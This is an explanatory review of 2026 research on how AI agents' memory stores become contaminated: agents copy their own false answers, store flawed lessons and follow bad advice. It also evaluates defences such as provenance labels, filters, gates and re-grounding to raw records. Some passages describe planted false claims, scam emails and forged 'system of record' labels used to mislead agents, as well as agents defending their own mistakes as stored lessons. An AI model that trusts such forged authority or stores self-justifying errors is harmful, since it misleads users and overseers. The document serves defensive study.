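*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the loop using a single fact, such as a figure of 68.91 million for an invented company. The false version differs by one digit. The store starts with ten records, some true and some false. At each step, the software picks eight records at random, the agent answers a plain question about the figure, and the software adds the answer to the store. The software repeats this 150 times without deleting any records or adding outside information.

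Their model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of records in the store, and f is the share of them that are false.
- k is the number of records the agent retrieves for each answer, here eight, and φ is the share of those that are false.
- γ(φ), the copy function, is the probability that the agent gives a false answer when a share φ of the retrieved records is false.

On average, each new answer changes the false share of the store by

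(γ̄(f) − f) / (n + 1)

where γ̄(f) is the average of γ(φ) over all the sets of records that the software might pick. The false share grows if the agent writes falsehoods more often than they already occur in the store, and shrinks if it writes them less often. Each answer also matters less as the store gets bigger.

The condition is simpler when falsehoods are rare. Each false record turns up in a share k/n of the draws, and the agent then copies it with probability γ(1/k), so false records multiply at a rate of γ(1/k) × k/n per step. The store as a whole grows at a rate of 1/n. False records therefore gain ground only if

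γ(1/k) > 1/k

With eight retrieved records, the threshold is 12.5%. This assumes that the agent makes no new errors when everything it retrieves is true.

For example, take a store with 100 records, five of them false. A draw of eight contains 0.4 false records on average.

| How often the agent copies one false record among eight | Expected new false records | Expected false share after one answer |
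|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 | 5.012 / 101 = 4.96% |
| 12.5% | 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05 | 5.05 / 101 = 5.00% |
| 20% | 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 | 5.08 / 101 = 5.03% |

The steps are tiny, but they all go in the same direction. In the last row, falsehoods still spread even though the agent sides with seven true records against one false record 80% of the time.

The false share can never reach 100%, because the store keeps its original true records. If it starts with one true record and nine false ones, and the agent adds 150 false answers, 159 of the 160 records (99.4%) are false. In stores that were 90% false, four models gave the right figure in 13% to 23% of single attempts. When each model had eight attempts, with a fresh draw of records each time, at least one attempt was right in 63% to 75% of cases, though the agent would still have to work out which one.

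### Two endings

Chen and colleagues ran this loop on five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. In the main test, each model worked on 44 invented facts, and nine out of ten records were false at the start.

| False share of the store after 150 answers | Runs (of 220) |
|---|---|
| Up to 31% | 39 |
| Between 31% and 51% | 8 |
| 51% or more | 173 |

If the final shares of false records had been spread evenly, about 45 runs would have ended in the middle band. Runs in the bottom group ended with 16% false records on average, and runs in the top group ended with 95%. The average over all runs was 79%, but only 8% of runs ended within ten percentage points of that, so an average is a poor summary of what happens to a store like this.

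The copy function explains much of the split. Gemma 3 27B gave a false answer at most 10% of the time when up to six of the eight records were false. With seven false records, the rate jumped to 93%, and with eight it was 100%. In a store of ten records with nine false, a draw of eight leaves out the one true record 20% of the time. The chance of a false answer is therefore

0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 94.4%

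After one answer, the expected false share is 9.944 / 11, or 90.4%, so it hardly changes. If the model happens to give the true figure, the share drops to 9 / 11, or 81.8%. A few more true answers would make draws with seven or eight false records uncommon, and the model would then rarely copy the falsehood. If it gives false answers instead, the one true record appears in fewer and fewer draws.

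The researchers checked this by replacing each model with a random process that followed its measured copy function. The simulated share of runs that ended mostly false came within nine percentage points of the real share for all five models. But the copy function has to be measured on enough different facts. When they used only three, they predicted that 9% of Gemma's runs would end mostly false, and 68% did.

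Runs also settled early. In 12 of the first 15, the direction in which the false share had moved after two answers matched the final outcome, and Chen and colleagues have no explanation for this. The pattern resembles how people's first attempt at recall anchors their later ones, and it suggests that outside corrections should come early.

### Starting with mostly true records

The agent is given no indication of which records to trust, so it is reasonable for it to adopt a figure that appears in nine out of ten. The tests on stronger models also started with nine false records out of ten, so their results are unsurprising too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false store in 20 of 20 runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, a combined rate of 85%. Chen and colleagues had predicted less than 50% for these models, both of which are now old. The result does show that a more capable model doesn't clean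 up such a store by itself.

When Gemma started with only one false record out of ten, 10 of its 20 runs still ended with mostly false records. With five false records at the start, 15 of 20 did.

Gemma's measured copy function can't account for this. It gives a copy rate of only 3% for one false record among eight, far below the 12.5% threshold, so nearly all these stores should have lost their false records. The mismatch probably arises because the 3% came from runs that started 90% false. In those runs, draws with a single false record occurred only after the store had lost most of its false records, so the low end of the curve comes from the facts on which Gemma copied least. The rate must have been much higher for other facts, but a single curve for each model doesn't show these differences.

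The researchers also tested real facts, using 36 capitals from Wikidata and another real capital as the false answer. The false share started at 10%. Comparing the agent's copy rate for one false record with the threshold correctly indicated whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. Only about 19 of the 360 runs ended mostly false, so always guessing that the false share would shrink could have been right up to about 340 times. The copy rates also came from the same runs whose direction they predicted, which makes this closer to a consistency check on the model than to a forecast. The low number of mostly false stores may matter more for real agents, because it suggests that a few errors about well-documented facts usually get diluted, while facts that exist only in the agent's memory, such as a project's deadline, are at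 greater risk.

Knowing the right answer made the models less likely to repeat false records, but did not reliably prevent it. When all eight retrieved records were false, the models repeated the wrong capital 71% of the time for the third of the facts they knew least well, and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. When the facts were invented, the models repeated the wrong answer every time.

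### A different search, a different result

Most real stores search by embedding instead of picking records at random. When Chen and colleagues switched to a search of that kind, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed as follows:

| False records at the start | Random selection | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 53% | 3% |
| 9 of 10 | 93% | 100% |

The drop of 50 percentage points in the first row is the experiment's most important limitation, because it means the thresholds and rates for random selection don't carry over to ordinary products. In a trial, the new search returned the same eight records on all 59 steps. The agent was therefore no longer reading its new answers, which breaks the loop. The store then stays mostly true or mostly false, depending on how it started.

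A real agent gets differently worded questions and writes differently worded answers, so its search results would probably vary more than this. A store that favours recent entries would also make the agent more likely to read its latest answers. The comparison covered only two models with ten facts each. The researchers then mixed fixed and random records in varying proportions to test their explanation that the steadiness of the search results is what matters, but the test was inconclusive.

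The 99.4% ceiling also depends on the store never deleting or overwriting records, since either can remove the last true one. Nor does the ceiling apply to a rolling summary, which has no separate records to count. The experiment followed one fact at a time, with one new record per answer, whereas a real assistant may write the same date in a plan, an email and a note on the same afternoon.

### When a filter protects the majority

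As a defence, Chen and colleagues tested a simple filter that stored a new answer only if it agreed with the majority of the retrieved records. The filter helped or did no harm with all five models when the store started mostly true, but it made all five worse when the store started mostly false. In a comparison of three models on seven new facts, the average final false share was 73%, 75% and 93% without the filter, and 99.4% for all three with it.

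When nine of the ten records are false, any draw of eight contains at least seven false ones, so the filter rejects every true answer and accepts every copy of the falsehood. Without the filter, a model that was good at spotting the right figure could add true records and gradually correct the store. The filter blocks those true answers, which is why it eliminated the differences between the models.

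This was a very crude filter, and better ones compare a new entry with something other than the agent's earlier answers. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a filter in which a model reads the source text and rates, from 0 to 1, how well the text supports the proposed entry. The model does this five times, and the software stores the entry only if the average is at least 0.7. The paper points out that filters based on relevance or novelty can't tell whether the source supports an entry. If Alice graduated in 2012, an entry with the year 2015 is just as relevant and new as the correct one.

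When half the entries in a test set were false and the source texts were short and clear, the filter reduced the false share of what the agent stored to 1.2% and kept all the correct entries. The authors treat this as a best case because the same family of models generated the texts and checked them.

In tests based on real conversations, the false share fell only to 34% in one set and 37% in the other. In the first set, the filter also rejected 42% of the correct entries. The researchers had put the correct facts into the store beforehand, so the filter could compare new claims with them. If an agent's memory instead contained "Deadline: 14 March" in three places, a correction from Dana would be the entry that didn't fit. Asking the model for five ratings would reduce random mistakes but wouldn't solve this problem, because all five would rest on the same three entries.

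### Failed actions that become advice

Lessons can go through the same loop as facts. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call it a "self-confirmation trap" when an agent makes a mistake during a task, defends it when reviewing its own work, and stores it as advice. In their example, an airline forbids customers to pay for booking changes with travel certificates. An agent tries to do so, and the system rejects the payment. The agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order and stores a lesson to reorder them and try again, which still recommends the forbidden payment. Storing an accurate note that the payment failed would not be a trap.

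Their remedy is to have other models examine the evidence before anything reaches memory. Two different models each attempt the task twice without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four attempts, along with the rules and the tool responses, and drafts lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the software stores it only if both approve.

Three people judged the stored lessons for a set of online shop tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. The second column shows the share of lessons they classed as self-confirmation traps. The third shows success on tasks the agents had not used to build their memory, which involved customer service for airlines, shops and telecoms companies.

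| How the agent built its memory | Traps among stored lessons | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 76.4% |
| Reviewing its own single attempt | 22% | 76.5% |
| ReasoningBank, one attempt | 16% | 77.9% |
| ReasoningBank, four attempts by the same model | 11% | 81.1% |
| Independent attempts and review | 5% | 85.1% |

An agent that only reviewed its own work learned almost nothing that helped with new tasks. But the vote accounts for only a small part of the new method's improvement, and most of the gain seems to come from comparing several attempts. On shop tasks the agents had already seen, success was 82.2% without memory, 87.1% with the new method minus its vote, and 88.6% with the vote. Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many lessons the annotators judged, so it's hard to know how precise the trap rates are.

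The vote removed many bad lessons. Out of every 100 drafted lessons, about 80 were correct and 20 were not, and the two reviewers together kept about 66 of the correct ones and two of the incorrect ones. One reviewer approved 40% of the incorrect lessons and the other approved 32%. Both approved 12%, close to the 13% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. So these two models made mostly different mistakes, unlike the two instances of Gemini in the Pokémon game, which worked from the same notes. Other pairs of models may share more of their errors. The reviewers had attempted the task themselves, so they could have kept their own misconceptions.

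To test whether a stored trap does harm, the researchers picked new tasks for which the search returned one. They ran each task with the lesson unchanged, with the lesson removed, and with its error corrected.

| What happened to the bad lesson | Agent repeated the error | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 50% | 40% |
| Removed | 30% | 55% |
| Corrected | 20% | 65% |

Each figure is based on 60 runs. The agent still made the error in 30% of runs without the lesson. A bad lesson often records something the model tends to do anyway, so the loop can start again after somebody deletes the lesson. These tests kept the memory fixed, so they don't show how quickly new traps would build up in an agent that keeps learning.

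### Following a bad memory

How much a false entry matters depends on how readily the agent follows it. In *The Compliance Trap*, Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026) gave agents working on websites short pieces of advice that looked plausible but were wrong for the task, and kept the advice in view throughout. The researchers wrote the advice for the main tests in advance, so the study covers how agents respond to false entries but not how they come to write them.

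On 77 WebArena tasks where memory affected the outcome, all five models followed the bad advice at the first step about two-thirds of the time. The last two columns cover only the tasks on which they followed it.

| Model | Followed the bad advice | Success on those tasks without memory | Success with the bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63% | 38% | 31% |
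| Qwen3.5 9B | 69% | 26% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 66% | 49% | 24% |

The drop is statistically clear only for the last two models. Results were firmer on a second set of 231 longer tasks, which the researchers built with a known correct path and a tempting wrong one. On these tasks, bad advice lowered success in all four models they tested, by 10 to 26 percentage points.

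Chen, Bai and Yuille conclude that stronger agents suffer more damage, which is true in percentage points, but stronger agents also start with higher scores. On the longer tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had the largest drop, from 33% to 7%, but still scored highest. The other three models started between 11% and 23% and all fell to about 1%.

Agents rarely returned to their original course after following bad advice. In the WebArena tests, once an agent's actions had diverged from what it did without memory, it returned to that course in 7% to 15% of cases with bad advice and 27% to 42% with good advice. Some longer tasks included a correction on the page and a memory containing advice to ignore it. Success on those tasks fell by 4 to 25 points. An outside correction therefore doesn't always break the feedback loop, even when the agent can see it.

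Good advice in memory raised success on the longer tasks by 25 to 31 points, and an agent made to distrust its memory loses some of that benefit. With Qwen3.5 27B, a warning to verify memories before acting on them reduced the damage from bad advice by 17 points, but also reduced the benefit of good advice by 11.

The researchers had more success with an agent that first tried each task without memory and read the good advice only if it failed. It did as well as one that always had the advice. They didn't test this method with bad advice, and the method works only if something outside the agent's memory shows that the first attempt failed. A website can reject a payment, for example, but the project assistant would have no sign that 14 March was wrong until the deadline had passed.

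## What labelling memories with their source prevents

If each of the assistant's three records of 14 March were labelled as coming from Dana's remark, an agent could count one source instead of three. It might still not act differently, and experiments on labels have produced less encouraging results than the idea suggests.

### What a provenance record can contain

For the entry about Dana's deadline, a full provenance record might look like this:

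| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Who produced the claim | Dana |
| When she made it | 3 February |
| When the software stored it | 3 February |
| How the agent knows | Reported by a person (other values: observed through a tool, inferred by the agent) |
| Records it came from | Line 212 of the meeting transcript |
| What produced the wording | A named model with a named extraction prompt |
| Revisions | Reworded on 17 February, earlier wording kept |
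| Standing | Unconfirmed |

The field for source records can hide the difference between evidence that supports a conclusion and anything that merely influenced it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, draws this distinction. A false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. Dana's remark supports the claim that the deadline may move. It also influenced the assistant's email to the supplier, but it doesn't support the email's flat statement that the deadline is 14 March.

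Software can log influence fairly reliably, because it assembles the model's input and can record what was in it. Deciding whether one text supports another takes judgement, usually a model's. The survey therefore has a category of "candidate" links, for cases where one text may have contributed content to another but nobody has established that the first supports the second.

Wang and colleagues also ask how a system produced each provenance record and what protects it from later changes. Few of the systems they reviewed are described as keeping logs that would reveal tampering. If a label is stored as ordinary text in a memory entry, anyone who can write to the memory can also write the label.

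A revision history helps an investigator but can confuse the agent. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on invented users whose circumstances changed over time. On questions about an earlier value, a system that mentioned the old value in a sentence within the current entry got 79 of 81 right, while one that stored old and new values as separate dated links got 72. Spencer's explanation is that the separate links put outdated values back in front of the model, though the two systems also differed in other ways.

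### Merging two entries

Provenance gets harder to keep when a model combines entries. Take two of the assistant's notes for the review:

- "Room B is free on 12 March." (Observed through the calendar tool.)
- "The client wants a printed agenda." (Inferred by the assistant.)

Suppose an agent's memory has two entries: "Room B is free on 12 March", labelled as coming from the calendar, and "The client wants a printed agenda", a guess labelled as coming from the assistant. At the next rewrite, a model merges them into "Room B is free on 12 March, and the client wants a printed agenda." If the store allows only one label per entry, keeping the calendar's label makes the guess look like something the agent looked up, while keeping the assistant's makes the room's availability look like a guess. Listing both labels is accurate, but a reader can't tell which half each one applies to. The software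 could instead record that the assistant wrote the merged entry, but after a few rewrites every entry in the store would have that label.

Each claim, rather than each entry, therefore needs its own source label. The software can either give the merged sentence two labels or keep the two entries separate.

Then the assistant draws a conclusion that depends on both: the client can have a printed agenda in Room B on 12 March, as the client wants. This is true only if the room is free and the guess is right, so

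P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

If the calendar is right 98% of the time and the guess has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that both are right is at most 60%, or about 59% if they are independent. Software should therefore trust a merged claim no more than the weakest source the claim needs.

The word "needs" matters. Suppose Dana later mentions that the client asked for a printed agenda. The conclusion can now rest on her report, and the assistant's guess is no longer necessary. The software should find the weakest source on each route to the conclusion and then use the best route:

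trust(claim) = max over routes (min over the sources on that route)

An observation might score 3, a report 2 and an inference 1. Before Dana's second remark, the only route to the conclusion combined the calendar (3) with the guess (1), so the conclusion scored 1, the lower of the two. Her remark adds a second route, which combines the calendar (3) with her report (2) and raises the conclusion's score to 2.

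Software that always took the lowest score, even from a source the conclusion didn't need, would leave the conclusion at 1. It would also downgrade a confirmed fact whenever someone repeated it as a rumour. The version with routes errs slightly too, because it gives no extra credit when independent sources agree, but that seems sensible in a store full of the agent's own copies.

### Labels, links and rules

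Developers can use a provenance record in three ways, which depend on different things.

A label, such as "unverified" or "according to Dana", is text given to the model along with the memory. It helps only if it changes how the model uses that memory.

A link leads from an entry to the record behind it, such as line 212 of the transcript. A reader who follows the link can catch a mistake the model made when it wrote the entry, but only if the transcript still exists.

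Software outside the model can enforce rules based on these labels. For example, it could refuse to send a supplier any date marked "unconfirmed". The model can't overlook such a rule or persuade the software to make an exception. But the software can only act on the label it has, so it would still send the email if an extraction step had wrongly marked Dana's remark as confirmed.

### Labelling Alice's clearance

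Most of the evidence on labels comes from the experiments with Alice, whose real clearance is viewer. Kwon kept the false claim that she is an admin and changed what the agent read about the claim's source. With no label, each of the five models wrongly granted 81% of requests. An agent that completely believes the claim would wrongly grant the same share, which depends only on the mix of requests in the test.

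Attributing the claim to a user lowered the rate to 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 79% for GPT-4o-mini, but did not change it for the other three models. A forged label saying the claim came from the "system of record" (the database an organisation treats as authoritative) left every model at 81%. In a further test with slightly different requests, falsely crediting claims to the IT department, HR or a security audit had the same effect.

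The forged labels are a weaker test than they appear, because an agent that already believes a claim completely can't believe it more. They show that a fake authority doesn't make the agent suspicious, but not how much that authority would count against a conflicting memory. Attribution to a user is more informative, because the rate had plenty of room to fall.

Kwon also added a note marking the entry as unverified. The table shows the results of separate tests with a false entry and a correct one. Without the note, every model wrongly granted 77% of requests when the entry was false, and referred none to a person unnecessarily when it was correct.

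| Model | False entry: requests wrongly granted | Correct entry: requests referred unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 0% |

The two Claude models heeded the note whether the memory was right or wrong, while the other three mostly behaved as they had without it. None of the five used the note to distinguish correct entries from incorrect ones, and it didn't contain the information they would have needed to do so.

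The effect of a tag also varied with the text around it. On entries that Mem0 had written, an "unverified" tag reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, and Claude Sonnet, the most cautious model in the table, had the highest rate. On the word-for-word store, the tag brought four models down to 6% or less but left Qwen at 72%. Kwon's summary that agents ignore such a tag is too strong. Developers would have to test the tag on their own model and store, because these results don't predict its effect elsewhere.

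A stronger note said the entry was known to be unreliable and told the agent to escalate to a person any request that depended on it. All five models stopped granting access wrongly, but they also escalated every request when Alice's stored clearance was correct. Kwon fairly calls this abdication, though the models were following the instruction, since the memory was their only evidence of her clearance.

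Finally, Kwon gave three of the models a staff directory to check. The memory described Alice as an admin, and the directory listed her as a viewer. All three models decided all 30 requests correctly and escalated none. They also granted legitimate requests when the two sources agreed. Kwon attributes this to the directory, not to the instruction to distrust memory, because agents followed the directory even when the memory came with no warning.

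However, the directory was always right and the prompt described it as authoritative, so an agent could have scored full marks by ignoring its memory. The test shows that a reliable outside source solves the problem, but not that agents can weigh two sources when either might be wrong. The project assistant may have no such directory. It could ask Dana, but its own email to the supplier wouldn't count as a second source, even if it looks official.

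### What a label adds

Bayes' rule gives the most that a careful reader could learn from a label:

odds(true | label) = odds(true) × P(label | true) / P(label | false)

An "unverified" label helps separate true entries from false ones only if the software applies it to them at different rates. Suppose a store has 100 entries, 80 of them true. If the software marks half of the true entries and half of the false ones, the marked group has 40 true entries and 10 false ones, so it is 80% true, the same as the whole store.

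If the software instead marks 8 of the true entries and 18 of the false ones, 31% of the marked entries are true (8 of 26), compared with 97% of the unmarked ones (72 of 74). The same word is now very useful because a person or program checked the entries before applying it.

Kwon's note was on the false entry in one test and on the correct entry in the other, so the fraction was 1. The note could only make an agent more cautious about everything. The directory worked because what it listed depended on Alice's real clearance.

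Chen and colleagues tested source labels in an experiment where an agent answers one question 150 times and stores each answer. Each store started with ten records, nine of them false, and they labelled every record with its origin. They predicted that the labels would make the models copy falsehoods less often. In one case the copying rate fell from 80% to 22%, but in another it rose from 31% to 58%. The stores ended up less contaminated for only two of the five models, or three when the researchers compared them with a larger set of unlabelled runs.

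Two of their unmarked runs show why origin was a poor guide to truth. Both used Gemma 3 27B and started with one true record and nine false ones. The agent got 148 of 150 answers right in one run and none right in the other. A "written by the agent" label would have gone on records that were 99% true in the first run and entirely false in the second, and the agent could not tell which run it was in.

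Chen and colleagues also varied how well the labels matched the truth. The stores ended up least false when the labels pointed to the true records, more false when the labels were shuffled, and most false when the labels pointed to the false records. All five models followed this order. According to the abstract, marking provenance changes nothing unless the mark correlates with truth.

The researchers withdrew their claim that a label's effect depends only on how well it tracks the truth after they added two in-between levels and all five models did worse with shuffled labels than with somewhat misleading ones. Results with shuffled labels were also closer to those with lying labels than to the midpoint, from which they infer that a useless label does harm in itself. Comparing shuffled labels with no labels would test this better.

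The formula gives the most an ideal reader could gain, but these models were not ideal readers, and some discounted the wrong records. Adding a source field to every memory should help only if the sources differ in reliability and the model can identify the reliable ones.

### A gate outside the model

Spencer proposes taking part of that decision away from the model. In Veracium, Spencer's open-source memory library, a gate checks what supports a claim before the agent can assert it. If the only support is something a third party wrote, such as an email the user received, the agent can't state the claim as true. It can appear only in a section marked as unverified.

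The gate came from tests on 14 invented users with weeks or months of chats and emails. Some of the emails contained planted claims, and one question per user checked whether the agent would repeat the claim as fact. One system stored anything from a third party as a claim by a named person. It repeated none of the 14 claims as fact when each was tested three times. Two systems that summarised everything into flat text each repeated two claims as fact.

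Having no failures on 14 claims is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%, and Spencer accepts that the difference between zero and two failures could be chance. The full transcript also had no failures, so the benefit seems to come from keeping the sender attached to the claim, whatever the format. In a smaller test with six scam emails of increasing subtlety, none were asserted with the store of claims, and three were asserted with a flat store. Spencer reports that an "unconfirmed" flag didn't prevent this.

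Spencer's result seems to conflict with Kwon's finding that attribution hardly mattered. But Spencer used Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer every question, and Haiku was the one model in Kwon's test that became much more cautious when a claim had a named source. Spencer's store might do worse with another model, which is a good reason to want a gate that doesn't rely on the model's caution.

A false claim can pass a simple gate when a summary combines it with a true one. In one of Spencer's tests, the agent stored the event "received an auto-renewal notice at $890". The user really had received the notice, so the agent was free to mention it, along with the false charge. Veracium now trusts anything of mixed origin no more than its weaker source. As Spencer describes it, this cap applies even when the weaker source isn't needed to support the claim, so it could downgrade a well-supported fact that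 also appears in an email.

Spencer added the gate after these results, so none of them cover it. The library comes with a small acceptance test. Spencer also replayed 200 real chat conversations with false content inserted into 15% of the 371 user messages (about 56), and a script found no leaks. With so few insertions, the true failure rate could still be around 5%, even if the script caught every leak. Spencer calls this a smoke test and lists a proper evaluation as future work.

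The gate can also block information that most people would want their assistant to know, such as that a dinner had moved. Before testing any memory system, Spencer gave a model the complete records and asked it 220 questions. It failed five because it declined to assert things supported only by somebody else's email, such as news from a relative. Spencer had some success with trusting known senders more while still blocking any demand for payment, including one from someone impersonating a known contact.

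The gate wouldn't solve the project assistant's main problem. If the software treats Dana as a user, her remark isn't third-party evidence, so the date passes the gate. The assistant's own guess about the printed agenda would pass too, because it isn't third-party evidence either. To stop self-contamination, a gate would also need a rule that nothing the agent wrote counts as support for a fact.

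### Which faults labels can fix

Confusion between speakers is the easiest fault to prevent, because the software can store each sender's name in a field that rewrites don't change. Each claim needs its own field, or the confusion will return the first time the agent merges memories.

Labels also make doubtful entries easy to find, provided they are in a separate field. Most stores search by meaning, and Kwon measured how similar different versions of the claim about Alice are under that kind of search. Compared with the flat claim, the version attributed to someone scored 0.95 and the version with "probably" scored 0.91, while an unrelated sentence scored 0.52. The search would barely distinguish the three versions of the claim. With a separate field, the software can list every inferred entry that contains a date before the assistant emails a supplier, or every job title that nobody has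 confirmed for a month. It could then check whether Alice is still an admin, which the label alone can't show.

If an entry turns out to be wrong, links let the software withdraw whatever came from it. Suppose Dana says she never confirmed 14 March. The software can follow the links from that entry to the answer it gave the colleague, the booking for the review and the email to the supplier. It can delete the stored answer, put the booking on hold and remind somebody to write to the supplier, since it can't unsend the email. If the client had separately confirmed the date, the booking could stay, because it wouldn't depend only on the wrong entry.

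Source links help remove a bad entry and its descendants only if the links are selective. An agent that reads eight entries before writing each new one, and records all eight as sources, creates entries with up to 64 sources two steps back and 512 three steps back. Soon nearly every entry descends from nearly every earlier one, and withdrawing one bad entry with its descendants would nearly empty the store. Recording only the entries the model lists as used keeps the number down, but if the model omits a bad source, the entries derived from it stay in the store.

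A label can't restore a detail that the entry has lost. In Spencer's check of stored memories, the better of two writing methods recorded only 84.5% of the facts correctly. An accurate source label on one of the remaining facts would name the right person, but the date might be wrong or missing. If a summary has dropped an instruction altogether, no entry is left to label. A link may lead back to the original words, but the repair then comes from the raw record rather than the label.

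A source label also cannot correct an error that was in the source. If Dana misread the client's letter and the real deadline is 24 March, the assistant's entry can correctly record her name, the date of the meeting and her exact words, and still give the wrong deadline. At most, the label can show the assistant whom to ask.

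## What going back to the raw records prevents

If the assistant's entry is "Deadline: 14 March", no label can restore Dana's "may", but line 212 of the meeting transcript still has it. Re-grounding means checking or rebuilding derived memory from raw records such as that transcript. Du advises developers to keep a full store of raw records for any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions. But storing the transcript does nothing until something makes the agent go back to it. Developers can arrange that in four ways:

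- **Periodic rebuilding.** After every k updates, a model writes the summary afresh from the log.
- **Checking before use.** When the assistant is about to act on "Deadline: 14 March", the software fetches line 212 and a model compares the entry with it.
- **Fetching raw pages.** The agent works from summaries and opens the transcript only when they don't contain what it needs.
- **No lasting summary.** The agent keeps the log, writes whatever notes it needs for one task, and deletes them afterwards.

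### Rebuilding the summary every k updates

If a detail survives each pass through the model with probability s, as in the earlier arithmetic, a rolling summary still contains it after n rewrites with probability sⁿ. If the model rebuilds the summary from the log at every kth update, the detail goes through at most k passes in a row (the rebuild and up to k − 1 rewrites), so the probability that it survives never drops below sᵏ.

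Suppose each rewrite has a probability s = 0.97 of keeping a given detail, and the agent rebuilds its summary from the raw records at every tenth update. The chance that the summary contains the detail is then 97% just after a rebuild and 74% just before the next one. In a rolling summary, which is never rebuilt, the chance falls to about 5% after 100 rewrites. A rebuild can also restore a detail that an earlier version had lost.

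Rebuilding limits how much loss accumulates, but each rebuild still loses some detail. That loss may be large, because the model has to shorten the whole log at once. If a detail has only a 60% chance of surviving the rebuild, its chance of survival falls to 46% before the next rebuild. With a rolling summary at s = 0.97, that chance would stay above 60% for the first 16 rewrites, so on these figures rebuilding would help only an agent that runs for longer than that.

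A model that considers a certain rule unimportant will probably leave it out of every rebuild, so the rule still needs a pinned copy.

Rebuilding also takes much more reading. Suppose each update adds 1,000 tokens to the log and the summary is 2,000 tokens long.

| How the agent updates its summary | Tokens read over 100 updates |
|---|---|
| Rolling summary only | 300,000 |
| Rebuild at every tenth update | 820,000 |
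| Rebuild at every update | 5,050,000 |

Over n updates, rebuilding the summary from the full log every k updates means reading roughly n²/2k times the tokens added per update, so an agent that runs twice as long needs about four times as much reading for its rebuilds. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) gives this quadratic growth as a reason to update summaries step by step, and names inconsistency and drift as the drawbacks. Once the log no longer fits in the context window, the model has to summarise it in parts and then merge those summaries, so each detail goes through at least two passes per rebuild.

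Lam and colleagues propose something similar in SSGM, their framework for governing agent memory. The agent works with a memory it can edit, while the software keeps an append-only log whose entries can't be changed. A background process periodically replays the log and corrects any drift in the editable memory.

They also offer a theorem on how much drift can accumulate. If each update adds at most ε, the total after T updates is at most Tε. If the software reconciles the memory with the log every N updates, the total is at most Nε plus any error left after reconciliation. For example, with ε = 0.001, the limit after 1,000 updates is 1 without reconciliation, and 0.01 plus the leftover error with reconciliation every ten updates.

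The theorem assumes that the leftover error stays small however long the log becomes, but a test would need to show this, and Lam and colleagues did not run one. They list bounded drift as a hypothesis for future work and suggest measuring it over more than 100 turns.

SSGM also rejects any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts. Lam and colleagues warn that this could block genuine changes, such as a user's new address. Checking every update would also slow the agent, so they suggest doing some of the checking while the agent is idle.

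### Checking an entry before acting on it

Comparing one entry with the passage it links to takes far less reading than rebuilding the memory, but the model can still miss a difference between them.

Developers can reduce checking further by doing it only before actions that matter. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) describes PlanFence, a system in which each plan lists the records it used. Before the agent does anything outside its own system, the software validates only the records that could affect that action. If the software can't finish the check, the agent has to replan or stop.

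A check that only confirms that memory entries haven't changed between the agent reading them and answering will miss entries that were already wrong. In Chu's own experiments, a gate of this kind never blocked an answer, even when one pipeline answered from memory with drug doses that were already out of date when the agent read them.

### TierMem's decision to open the log

A model that writes a summary must choose what to keep before anyone has asked a question. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "severe peanut allergy" that becomes "dietary preferences" in a summary. When the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the agent no longer has the fact it needs.

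The TierMem system keeps both the original conversation and summaries of it. The software stores the conversation in pages of about 1,000 tokens, with the time and speaker of each message, and never edits those pages. When a page is full, a model summarises it, and the software links the summary to the page.

To answer a question, TierMem goes through these steps:

1. It searches the summaries.
2. A small model, the router, reads the question and the summaries found, and decides whether they are enough.
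3. If they are, the agent answers from them. If not, it opens the linked pages first, and can then search further for up to three rounds.
4. When the agent has opened raw pages, a model extracts the relevant facts with a supporting quotation for each. Ordinary software then looks for the quotation in the pages, so the model can't invent a page number.

The quotation check is useful, but it confirms only that the quoted words are in the log, not that they support the fact. If the software can't find the quotation, it falls back on matching keywords.

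To train the router, Zhu and colleagues had the system answer questions both from summaries and from raw pages. When the system got the right answer only from the raw pages, the question became an example of when to open them. Training also penalised the router for opening pages unnecessarily. One question in their tests was which books Joanna had recommended to Nate. The summaries mentioned a fantasy series but no title, so the router sent the agent to the raw pages.

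The researchers tested TierMem with GPT-4.1-mini, now an old model, on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, two sets of questions about long conversations. The token figures are averages per question and include the router's input.

| What the agent reads | LoCoMo: correct | LoCoMo: input tokens | LongMemEval: correct | LongMemEval: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 260 | 67.8% | 380 |
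| Raw pages when the router asks for them | 85.1% | 3,980 | 75.2% | 4,895 |
| Raw pages every time | 87.3% | 7,398 | 80.8% | 7,298 |

The router recovered about four-fifths of the accuracy that summaries had lost on LoCoMo and just over half on LongMemEval. It cut the average time per LoCoMo question from 17.2 seconds to 6.8.

The paper's main figure, a 54.1% reduction in input tokens, excludes the tokens the router reads. With those included, the reduction is 46% on LoCoMo and 33% on LongMemEval, and neither figure accounts for writing the summaries. On LoCoMo, the router scored almost ten points higher than summaries alone but used about 15 times as many tokens.

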